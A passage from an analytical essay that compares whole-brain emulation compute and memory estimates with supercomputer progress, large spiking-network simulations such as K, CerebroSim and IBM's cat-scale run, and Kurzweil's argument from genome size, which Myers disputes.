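The computing requirement becomes very large if every protein counts as a processor. Sandberg and Bostrom list Thagard's estimate as 10^23 FLOP/s, based on up to 10^17 protein molecules, which implies a million operations per second for each. The number of molecules is also very uncertain. Thagard estimated that a typical cell contains a billion proteins, and a billion in each of 10^11 neurons makes 10^20, a thousand times the number Sandberg and Bostrom list.

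The highest estimate in the same list, 10^28 FLOP/s, comes from Jack Tuszynski (2006). He counted the protein units that make up microtubules, part of a cell's internal scaffolding, and assumed that each stores a bit and can switch every nanosecond. AI Impacts reproduced the list but warned that some entries did not look credible. Tuszynski's method has the same weakness as Kurzweil's use of a synapse's reset time, because both rely on how fast something could switch, without evidence that the brain uses the switching to compute.

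Thagard did not aim to replace electrical models. He compared models to maps, saying that a world map is enough to show that Italy lies south of Switzerland, but a hiker in the Alps needs more detail. His evidence shows that molecules affect thought, but not that a program has to track each molecule.

The usual reply is that fine detail matters only if it changes behaviour at the level above. When it doesn't, a model can leave it out, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer can imitate a computer by tracking its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits, because small variations in current leave the bits unchanged. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a modeller can't safely ignore the detail below any level. If the brain had no scale separation at any level, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

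Some of the chemistry looks possible to simplify. Biologists have identified about 200 kinds of molecule involved in changing the strength of synapses, but many of them may be parallel ways of carrying out a few basic functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Gene activity changes over minutes or hours, but the table's figures are based on updating every chemical and protein 10,000 times per second. Updating the slow ones once a second would cut the computing they require by a factor of 10,000, so the figures for levels 6 and 7 are probably much too high even if the chemistry matters.

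The tiny spines on which many synapses sit contain so few molecules of some kinds that chance affects the reactions. A chemical switch that would hold its state in a larger volume can flip at random in a spine, and a model based on average concentrations would miss this. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might be enough to reproduce the statistics of these events, without modelling each molecule.

Small disturbances can also spread. Houweling and Brecht (2008) found that stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decisions. An approximate model may still be adequate, because the living brain works despite its own noise. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour will differ in detail from the original brain's but will still be something that brain might have done.

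This reply seems right as a standard, and Carlsmith used much the same one for matching the brain's task performance. But it does not settle at what level detail stops mattering, which Zanichelli and colleagues still called a strictly empirical question in 2025.

### Koene's objection

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop, later rejected the report's claim to be a roadmap. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he complained that it dealt almost entirely with mapping the brain's structure. It did not explain how researchers would work out what an unfamiliar component does, a problem engineers call system identification.

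In system identification, researchers treat a component as a closed box, record the signals going in and coming out, and fit a mathematical function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Koene's example was Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The replacement often needed to reproduce only the timing and pattern of spikes. Similarly, someone modelling a computer chip this way would record whether each voltage was above or below a threshold, and could ignore the heat.

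Koene's criticism is fair, although Sandberg and Bostrom had acknowledged the gap. They listed the assumption that scientists could understand each component well enough to simulate it, and described estimating a model's settings from brain images as the hardest and least understood step. Some synapses, for instance, are silent until stimulation activates them, yet look the same as active ones in electron micrographs. But Sandberg and Bostrom gave no plan for solving the problem, and the tables of computing requirements depend on a solution, because nobody can count the operations in an update without knowing the equations.

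Koene guessed that an emulation would mix levels, with most of the brain at one level and finer detail only where local processes require it. He thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein. The table's figures suggest that the exceptions would have to be very rare. If one percent of the brain needed level 6, that part alone would take 10^23 FLOP/s, ten times the table's requirement for the whole brain at level 5.

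### The price of 10^18 FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom used the supercomputer trend to predict that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. Their starting point was wrong. They dated 10^15 FLOP/s to 2008 because the American supercomputer Roadrunner reached that speed then, but they put Roadrunner's price at about $100 million. The dates in their forecast are therefore for a $100 million machine. Their own price formula gives about 2026 for 10^18 FLOP/s at $1 million.

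No supercomputer had reached 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019. That year the US Department of Energy ordered one called Frontier, designed for 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, for about $600 million. It passed 10^18 in 2022. The price was about $400 million per 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 400 times the printed forecast, or four times the forecast for a $100 million machine.

El Capitan, a newer American supercomputer, runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues say such machines typically cost $600 million, or about $345 million per 10^18 FLOP/s. From Roadrunner in 2008 to El Capitan in 2024, the computing that a dollar buys rose about 280-fold, or tenfold every 6.7 years. This rate is close to the one Sandberg and Bostrom took from commodity computers and far slower than the tenfold every 3.7 years they expected of supercomputers. If it continues, 10^18 FLOP/s will cost $1 million in about 2042, the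 date in the commodity column.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. At the slower pace, a $1 billion machine would reach 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2049, or the corrected 10^21 in about 2042. The hardware part of the conclusion therefore still holds, but only for a very expensive project.

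Chips made for AI are cheaper per operation because they work with less precise numbers. A thousand H100s perform about 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision and cost about $30 million, at roughly $30,000 each, not including the equipment to connect them. But each chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 8,000 terabytes that the table lists for a spiking network would take 100,000 chips and cost about $3 billion. El Capitan exceeds the speed listed for level 4, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory are only about two-thirds of what that level requires.

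## What supercomputers reached by 2013 and what they have simulated since

The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, provides a direct check on Kurzweil's supercomputer dates. It ranks the machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, the standard precision for scientific work.

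### The forecasts for 2013 and 2025

Japan's K computer, at a RIKEN institute in Kobe, was the first machine to pass 10^16 FLOP/s (10 petaFLOP/s). It ran at 8.16 petaFLOP/s in June 2011, before it was complete, and TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) lists it at 10.51 petaFLOP/s. Kurzweil's chart had put this milestone in 2013, more than a year later. He had also made a more optimistic prediction, telling Computerworld that two Japanese machines would reach 10^16 FLOP/s by 2010, but the fastest computer at the end of that year, China's Tianhe-1A, reached only 2.57 petaFLOP/s. In TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), China's Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.86 petaFLOP/s, more than three times the threshold.

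On the same chart, supercomputers reach 10^19 FLOP/s, Kurzweil's requirement for uploading a person, in 2025. The record at the end of that year was less than a fifth of this, with El Capitan first at 1.809 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). China's LineShine took the lead in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOP/s and still held it in November, according to TOP500 (2026). Between K and LineShine, the record rose about 209-fold in 14.6 years, or tenfold every 6.3 years, while Kurzweil's chart assumed tenfold every four years. If the slower pace continues, the record will reach 10^19 FLOP/s in about 2030.

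Computers had passed 10^19 FLOP/s by 2025 if the less precise arithmetic common in AI counts. A variant of the Linpack test lets a computer do most of the work at low precision and then correct the answer. On this test, TOP500 lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaFLOP/s and two other American machines, Aurora and Frontier, at more than 11 each. LineShine, which has no special low-precision hardware, reached 7.92. Manufacturers' ratings can show an even wider gap between high and low precision. NVIDIA rates Germany's JUPITER at one exaFLOP/s at 64 bits and up to 90 for AI.

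Many of the largest AI clusters never appear on the list. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology-policy researcher at the University of California, said LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The 100,000 H100 chips in xAI's Colossus have a combined peak of nearly 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, nearly ten times Kurzweil's figure of 10^19.

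Whether the 2025 forecast came true therefore depends on the precision of the operations counted. Kurzweil was extending the record of conventional supercomputers, which is measured in 64-bit operations, and by that measure his forecast will probably be about five years late. But a brain model may not need 64-bit numbers throughout. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for the strength of a synapse, so low-precision speed is a reasonable measure of capacity for at least part of the work. Low-precision speeds don't continue the trend in the older 64-bit records, though, because part of the increase comes from making each operation easier.

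Kurzweil's forecasts for cheap hardware did worse. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second sometime between about 2020 and 2025. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 for $999 and performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits, roughly 180 times too few. NVIDIA also advertises 1.8 × 10^15 at 4 bits, which assumes the card can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Even that is less than a fifth of the target, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. The forecast looks much better against the lower brain estimate that Kurzweil adopted in 2024, 10^14 calculations per second. The card comes within a factor of two of that at 32 bits and passes it at lower precision.

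### One second of activity in forty minutes

In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann of Germany's Jülich Research Centre used the whole of the K computer to simulate a network of spiking neurons. The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, and one second of its activity took 40 minutes to compute, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) give slightly larger numbers in their technical account, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*: 1.86 billion neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses and 2,482 seconds, or just over 41 minutes.

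These were point neurons with random connections. Each received 6,000 synapses and fired an average of 4.5 times per second. The program recalculated every neuron's state each tenth of a millisecond. Synapses between excitatory neurons (those that push others towards firing) changed strength depending on when the neurons fired. The team was testing its software and the computer, and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain.

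The network had about one forty-sixth as many neurons as a human brain and ran 2,482 times slower than real time. Multiplied together, these factors put K about 115,000 times short of simulating a full-sized network in real time. If size is measured in synapses instead, of which the brain has 10^14 to 10^15, the shortfall is a factor of 22,000 to 220,000.

This is a surprising result for a computer that had passed Kurzweil's threshold. He meant 10^16 to cover functional simulation, which need not represent individual neurons, so the run doesn't refute his estimate. But the shortfall is also far too large to explain by a lack of arithmetic. Kunkel and colleagues put the cost of updating a neuron at around 10 floating-point operations per step. For one second of activity, that makes

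1.86 × 10^9 neurons × 10 operations × 10^4 steps ≈ 1.9 × 10^14 operations,

which K could in principle do in a fiftieth of a second. About 5 × 10^13 spikes also arrived at synapses. Even at 100 operations for each arrival, the top of Carlsmith's range, they would add only half a second. By the same count, updating 86 billion such neurons in real time takes 8.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within K's rated speed.

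### Where the time goes

K spent most of the 41 minutes moving and looking up data. The program stored each synapse with the neuron that received its signals, and spread the neurons evenly over 663,552 processor cores. A neuron with 6,000 targets therefore had targets on fewer than one percent of the cores. But the program sent every spike to every core, and each core had to check whether any of its own neurons was a target. The network fired about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given core.

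When a spike did have a target on a core, the core had to fetch the synapse from an unpredictable place in memory. Processors are fast when the next piece of data lies beside the last one, because they load neighbouring data together. A fetch from a random location can take as long as hundreds of additions, and here it brought in data for only a few operations. When Kunkel and colleagues made the stored records smaller, the same network ran faster even though the calculations were the same, which is good evidence that these fetches slowed the simulation.

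Memory also limited the size of the network. The simulation used 1.07 petabytes, or about 96 bytes per synapse. Only part of that described the synapse itself (24 bytes for synapses between excitatory neurons, according to RIKEN). Much of the rest was used to find each sending neuron's synapses. At 96 bytes each, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill roughly 10 to 100 petabytes.

Later software removed some of this waste. In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (2018), Jordan, Ippen and colleagues replaced the broadcast with a scheme that sends spikes only to the processors that need them. The messages are still small for the network. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues measured an average of 357 bytes in a simulation on LineShine, whereas network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. If sent separately, 357-byte messages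 would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by using the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. The average delay in their model is about 76 time steps, so the program can bundle spikes going the same way and forward them before they are due. This made the whole simulation 59 to 262 percent faster than it was with standard communication methods. The computer still sustained only 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1 percent of the peak speed of the processors in use.

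That percentage is normal for programs that spend most of their time moving data. The TOP500 organisers also publish results for HPCG, a benchmark designed to resemble such programs. LineShine scores 22 petaFLOP/s on it, one hundredth of its Linpack speed, and Japan's Fugaku, K's successor, scores 16. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. The second ratio is probably the better guide to progress in brain simulation, so the Linpack record looks too optimistic as a forecast of what neuroscientists will be able to run.

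### How Modha reached 36.8 petaFLOP/s

Dharmendra Modha's estimate for the human brain, 36.8 petaFLOP/s and 3.2 petabytes of memory, follows from scaling up an IBM simulation the size of a rat's cortex, which Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, described. It had 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, and ran on a Blue Gene/L computer with 8 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of about 92 teraFLOP/s (9.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s). With 22 billion neurons, the human cortex is 400 times as large:

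400 × 92 teraFLOP/s = 36.8 petaFLOP/s

400 × 8 terabytes = 3.2 petabytes.

The calculation counts the computer's entire peak speed as necessary for the network, including capacity wasted while the processors waited for data. It is therefore a rough practical guide to the size of machine needed, but a poor measure of how much the cortex computes. The rat network also ran slower than real time, taking nine seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired once per second on average, and longer when they fired more often. A human-scale network on a proportionally larger computer would be just as slow, so running it in real time would take about 330 petaFLOP/s even at that low firing rate. The estimate also leaves out the cerebellum and everything else outside the cortex.

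Tianhe-2 had 92 percent of the required speed by June 2013. Memory was further behind. When Kunkel and colleagues wrote in 2014, the computer with the most memory was IBM's Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 1.5 petabytes, less than half of what Modha estimated was needed.

### Runs as large as a brain

Several groups have since simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The table lists the best-known large runs. Slowdown is the seconds of computing needed per second of simulated activity, and dashes mark missing figures.

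| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, half a mouse cortex, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Point | Blue Gene/L | 10, at 1 spike per second |
| IBM, rat-scale, 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | Point | Blue Gene/L | 9, at 1 spike per second |
| IBM, cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | Dawn (Blue Gene/P) | 643, at 1 spike per second |
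| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point, simplified for a chip | Sequoia | 1,542 |
| Diesmann's team, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | K | 2,482, at 4.5 spikes per second |
| Fudan University, human-scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics chips | – |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | Fugaku | – |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine | – |
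| Human cortex on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | JUPITER | Projection, not a run |

In 2012, IBM's Sequoia network had six times as many neurons as the human brain, but only about 256 synapses per neuron. It consisted of two billion copies of a small circuit that IBM was developing for a brain-inspired chip. Each copy had 256 neurons and a grid of 256 by 256 possible connections, each either on or off. This regularity allowed such a large network to fit into 1.5 petabytes.

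Most of the other large runs also saved memory by simplifying the wiring. Kunkel and colleagues note that the modular structure of IBM's cat-scale network let the program use only about 16 bytes per synapse, a sixth of what their own random network needed on K. Fudan's model averages about 560 synapses per neuron, at most a third to a half of most estimates for the brain. Smaller test networks in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the group's account of its software, averaged only about 100.

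K later ran a much larger network, the 68-billion-neuron model described in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, at 578 times slower than real time. The cerebellum's granule cells have so few inputs that they take far less memory than cortical neurons. The model's layered structure also let its developers divide it into tiles and keep most connections within a tile or between neighbouring tiles. The same developers had already used K to simulate a model of layered cortex. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it had 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, more than twice as many synapses as Diesmann's team had simulated. All three simulations ran on K, so much of the difference in size came from the kind of network and the way the program stored it.

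The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku is small by these standards but much more detailed. It uses compartment models of neurons and, according to SciTechDaily, covers 86 connected regions. Developers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions based its cells and connections on the Allen Institute's databases. The run occupied almost all of Fugaku, but Feng and colleagues cite a speed of 7.3 petaFLOP/s, less than 2 percent of the machine's Linpack score. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as this model.

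The JUPITER network is still a plan, though news reports have described it as an achievement. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that researchers had demonstrated that a network matching the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER. The claim is based on *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025). The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 graphics chips of a different computer, Italy's Leonardo.

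For larger networks, Golosio and colleagues used dry runs, in which four processors each built their share of a huge network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This showed how much memory each processor would need and how long construction would take. The results give good reason to expect that JUPITER could hold a network of this size. They do not show how fast the network would run, because the processors exchanged no spikes, and Golosio and colleagues call spike communication the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons.

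CerebroSim is therefore the strongest result so far for a network of human size. In 2013 Diesmann predicted that exascale computers, which he hoped to see within a decade, would be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses. The first such computer passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, and Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on another in 2026. Diesmann seems to have been right about the size of network these computers could hold. The simulation's speed is harder to judge, because Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain activity it covered.

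### The dispute over the cat

The argument over what such simulations amount to became public in November 2009. Modha's group had just presented its cat-scale network in *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009). The paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Berkeley Lab announced the award under the title *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (2009), and The Register went further with the headline *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009). Modha said the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

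Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, copied to reporters, calling the claim a hoax. He objected that IBM's neurons were points with no branches or detailed ion channels, and that its synapses were trivial. He thought researchers had been running networks of this kind for decades, and that IBM had only used a bigger computer to run a larger one. In his view, the result fell short of even an ant's brain.

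Markram was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain, but calling the paper a hoax seems unfair. The group did run the cortical simulations described in the paper's subtitle, with 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses. Comparing the network's size to a cat's brain was misleading because readers may imagine that the network could do something a cat does.

Markram's main complaint also assumes that a simulation must model neurons in great detail, as his own project did. Neuroscientists still dispute this, and Modha's group held that spikes were the right level at which to study the brain's computing. If point neurons turn out to be good enough, their lack of branches doesn't matter. Even then, IBM's network would not have been a cat's cortex, because its connections did not come from a map of any cat's brain and nobody had shown that it could see, learn or control a body as a cat's brain does.

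### Why size is not enough

The same objection applies to networks of human size. The mathematician Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told New Scientist that even with simulations as large as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain" (quoted by Tangermann). Matching the number of neurons and synapses does not determine which neurons connect, how strongly, or what the resulting circuits do.

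CerebroSim uses real anatomical data but still leaves much of the brain's detail undetermined. Feng and colleagues based the model's large-scale wiring on magnetic resonance imaging, which can estimate how strongly different regions connect. They divided the cortex into 18,432 blocks and the rest of the brain into 1,536. The model has 16 billion cortical neurons and 70 billion others, so an average block contains about 870,000 neurons in the cortex and about 46 million elsewhere. The scans constrain the connections between blocks. Within each block, the model uses a standard circuit, and it draws the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random.

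The program draws its synapses at random, so it does not have to store them in memory. Whenever a neuron fires, the program can restart the random-number generator from the same seed and produce the same targets, strengths and delays again. In a test on a small part of the network, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. The method works only if the synapses never change. Growth and experience have shaped a living brain's connections, and no known formula could regenerate them from a seed and a few averages.

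Feng and colleagues left out learning because they say biologists do not know enough to set the rules for changing synapses across a whole brain. They compared a normal version of the network with one representing epilepsy, and plotted spikes from 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The epileptic version fired more irregularly. This result is plausible, but it is far from a test of whether the model reproduces a person's brain. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scanner signals. A closer match would still be weak evidence about individual connections, because each point in a scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

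Large generic networks can still be useful to neuroscientists. According to Kunkel and colleagues, a cortical neuron gets only about half its inputs from its own neighbourhood, so researchers using a small model have to make up the other half. A larger model can generate those signals itself. Diesmann also argues that large networks behave in ways that small ones do not, which researchers can discover only by running them. The speed of the simulations limits what researchers can study. Kunkel and colleagues estimated that studying learning, which takes minutes or hours in a living brain, would take 100 to 10,000 hours of computing at the speeds they achieved.

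## What the size of the genome says about the brain's design

CerebroSim, the human-sized network that ran on LineShine, did not have to store its synapses because a short program and some random seeds could regenerate them on demand. A fertilised egg also produces an enormous network from much less information. The human genome, a person's inherited DNA, has about three billion base pairs, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Kurzweil inferred that the brain's innate design must be simple enough for engineers to manage. His argument concerns the number of bytes needed to describe that design, so it does not provide an estimate of the FLOP/s a brain requires.

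### From base pairs to lines of code

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, or base, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Each base has a fixed partner on the opposite strand, so a base pair represents one choice out of four, or two bits. Ganapati reported the calculation as Kurzweil explained it in 2010:

1. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
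2. Lossless compression, which removes redundancy but allows a program to restore every base exactly, reduces this to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. A program of 25 million bytes has about a million lines of code.

Exactly three billion base pairs would come to 750 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure of 800 million bytes matches the 3.2 billion pairs given in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain.

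When critics attacked the calculation, Kurzweil replied that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He denied that he wanted to work out the brain from its DNA, calling the argument "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering", and said the knowledge would come from studying brains. He had also told his audience that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it.

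### Whether the genome compresses to 50 million bytes

Kurzweil's figure for the size of the compressed genome changed repeatedly. He gave 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and again in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, where he attributed the number to "routine data compression" at about 30 to 1. He gave 12 million bytes in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), 30 to 100 million in *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2005 book, and 50 to 100 million in a talk (Kurzweil, 2007).

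A note to the 2005 book gives two calculations. One counts genes, the stretches of DNA that specify proteins:

26,000 genes × 3,000 bases × 2 bits ≈ 20 million bytes.

A gene specifies each amino acid, the building block of proteins, with a sequence of three bases. The 64 possible sequences encode only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so different sequences often encode the same amino acid, and only about 4.4 of the six bits in each sequence carry information. This reduces the total to about 15 million bytes, and Kurzweil expected ordinary compression to bring it below 12 million. He then assumed that the DNA controlling when genes are active holds as much information as the genes, for a total of 24 million. These results are close to his earlier figures of 12 and 23 million, which may therefore also have come from counting genes.

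The other calculation compresses the whole genome. Kurzweil cited Sato and colleagues (2001) for the claim that lossless compression can shrink genetic data by 90 percent, which would leave 80 million bytes. Getting below 80 million would also require replacing much of the DNA outside the genes with a shorter program that does the same job. So by the figures he cited, lossless compression alone does not reach the 50 million bytes he gave in 2010.

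Actual compression programs do not come close to either number. In *naive compression of genetic data*, Cook (2021) found that the four letters in one DNA file were so nearly equal in frequency that each carried 1.998 bits on average. Compressing DNA much below two bits per base therefore requires finding longer patterns. Specialised programs such as GeCo3 use these patterns to compress human DNA to about 1.6 bits per base. At that rate, the genome takes up about 640 million bytes, 13 times Kurzweil's figure.

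The 90 percent reduction may be measured from a text file, which uses eight bits for each letter. Switching to two bits per base already saves 75 percent. A 90 percent reduction from eight bits would leave 0.8 bits per base, or 320 million bytes for the genome. That is half the size good compressors achieve, but still more than six times 50 million bytes.

Kurzweil's main example of redundancy was Alu, a sequence of about 300 bases that he said occurs 300,000 times. That many copies would make up only 3 percent of the genome. There are actually more than a million copies, which make up about a tenth of the genome, as biologists had already reported with the draft human genome in 2001. But the copies have mutated separately over millions of years, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference. Repeats of all kinds account for about half the genome, so even deleting them all would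 leave 400 million bytes.

Kurzweil's figure looks much better as an estimate of useful information. Random mutations in DNA that does nothing are hard to compress, because no pattern predicts them, but the body doesn't need them. Rands and colleagues (2014) estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2 percent of the human genome, which suggests that changes there tend to do harm. At two bits per base, that share holds about 66 million bytes. Only about 1 percent of the genome codes for proteins, so by this estimate there is far more useful DNA that doesn't code for proteins than DNA that does, and Kurzweil underestimated it by assuming that the two hold equal amounts of information.

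The 8.2 percent figure is disputed. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of the genome, reported biochemical activity in about 80 percent of it. But DNA can take part in a chemical reaction without affecting the organism, and an onion's genome is about five times as long as ours. The lower estimate therefore seems a better guide to how much of the genome matters. It gives roughly Kurzweil's 50 million bytes, though without lossless compression.

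### What "half for the brain" can mean

The 2005 book says that slightly more than half of the information describes the brain's initial state, but gives no calculation. Genes do not divide into separate sets for the brain and the rest of the body. Hawrylycz and colleagues (2012) found that about 84 percent of genes are active somewhere in the adult human brain, and most of those are active in other organs too. For example, RHEB stands for "Ras homolog enriched in brain", but this protein helps cells throughout the body adjust their growth to the available nutrients, so the liver needs its gene as much as the brain does.

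An upper limit does not require such a division, because the whole genome can be counted. Kurzweil did this in another of the book's notes, assigning all 100 million bytes to the brain and rounding up to 10^9 bits.

The conversion to lines of code is also imprecise, because it divides the size of compressed DNA by 25 bytes per line, which is a figure for uncompressed program text. Programs are repetitive and often compress to a quarter of their size or less, so 25 million compressed bytes correspond to something like four million lines.

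None of these corrections is enough to defend the view Kurzweil was attacking. At 25 bytes per line, the entire uncompressed genome is equivalent to 32 million lines, and a trillion lines would be about 30,000 times as many. If the number of bytes in the genome limits the length of a program for the brain's innate design, Kurzweil's argument doesn't need the compression or the division by two. It is harder to establish whether the genome does set that limit.

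### The machine that reads the description

Mathematicians measure the complexity of an object by its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros in a row have a short description, because a short program can print zero a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

In 2007, Kurzweil compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by applying one formula repeatedly. A detailed picture of the set could fill billions of bytes, yet he described its design as "six letters long". He thought the genome was related to the brain as the formula is to the shape, except that the brain's growth also involves chance.

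Six characters are enough only for a reader who already knows how to multiply complex numbers, when to stop repeating and how to turn the results into a picture. Description length always depends on the machine that reads the description. If K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for object x on machine A, and K_B(x) is the length on machine B, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes A imitate B. The value of c is the same for every object, so mathematicians can often ignore it when comparing descriptions of ever larger objects. For a single object, c may be larger than everything else in the formula.

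Christley and colleagues (2009) compressed the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to about four million bytes. They stored only its differences from a reference human genome, so restoring it also required the reference. Without using a reference, they would have needed a file more than a hundred times as large.

In Kurzweil's argument, machine B is a fertilised egg in a womb and machine A is a computer. The program for a newborn's brain is therefore no longer than the genome plus a description of the egg, its surroundings and the relevant chemistry. Kurzweil considered part of this addition, namely the proteins that control which genes are active and the molecular machinery that builds new proteins, and judged that including them would not change the order of magnitude. This is plausible for the machinery's parts, since the genome specifies them, but he did not estimate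 the length of a program that would make a computer behave like a cell.

That program might be short if it could work from the basic laws of physics, which fit on a few pages, but no computer could run it for long enough to produce a brain. A practical program would need shortcuts, such as rules for how proteins fold and how growing axons find their targets, and each shortcut would make it longer. The genome may therefore limit the length of the shortest possible program, but a practical program could exceed that limit.

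In *Complexity of Intelligence*, a commentary on the dispute, the blogger ewjordan (2010) accepted that a simulation of the brain would probably need more than 50 million bytes, but thought a program with roughly the brain's abilities would almost certainly fit within that limit. He argued that DNA and cells are well suited to folding proteins and copying themselves, because life depends directly on those processes, but that nothing suggests they are especially suited to producing intelligence. If so, a computer program for intelligence should not need to be much longer than the genetic one.

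This version of the argument avoids the need to simulate cells, but its conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A lack of evidence that cells have an advantage does not prove that they have none. Evolution has also had hundreds of millions of years to produce nervous system designs that suit growing tissue. It is reasonable to guess that the two programs would be similar in length, but the argument does not establish an upper limit on that length.

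### Myers against Kurzweil

Besides disputing Kurzweil's dates, Myers argued in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome does not contain the brain's design at all. It contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, and the brain takes shape as hundreds of billions of cells interact. He called the genome the data and development the program, so Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to turn that data into a working brain.

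Myers used the protein RHEB to show how much Kurzweil's calculation omitted. RHEB has only 184 amino acids, and Myers calculated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But biologists had to discover what it does by changing the amount of one protein and measuring the effect on others, because nobody could have calculated its function from its sequence.

The figure of 12 bytes is unfair to Kurzweil, who had noted that genes compress much less well than the rest of the genome. By his figure of 4.4 bits per amino acid, RHEB takes about 100 bytes. Myers was right on the larger point, though, when he predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unfamiliar protein sequence and list all of its functions. That remained true even though the program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins that year. But his prediction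 was about how hard it is to derive a brain from DNA, which Kurzweil had not proposed to do.

After Kurzweil's reply, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) raised an objection that does bear on the limit. Myers argued that the size of the seed of information that starts a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

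Whether this objection works depends on where the added information comes from. When fixed rules act on a fixed starting point, the result can look far more complicated than either, but describing it takes no more bits than describing both, plus a few to specify when to stop. This is also true when the rules govern interactions between cells. New information can enter only through chance or from outside. The games on Myers's processor come from outside, since programmers write them and users install them. The equivalent for a brain is learning, which Kurzweil had explicitly excluded.

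A program that only has to produce some healthy newborn brain can generate the random differences between neurons itself. Myers pointed out that every pyramidal neuron in the cortex is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome does not specify the differences. An exact description of one newborn's brain would have to include all these differences and would be very long. The program would fail if it made all the neurons identical, as Myers warned, but Kurzweil had described random variation within limits.

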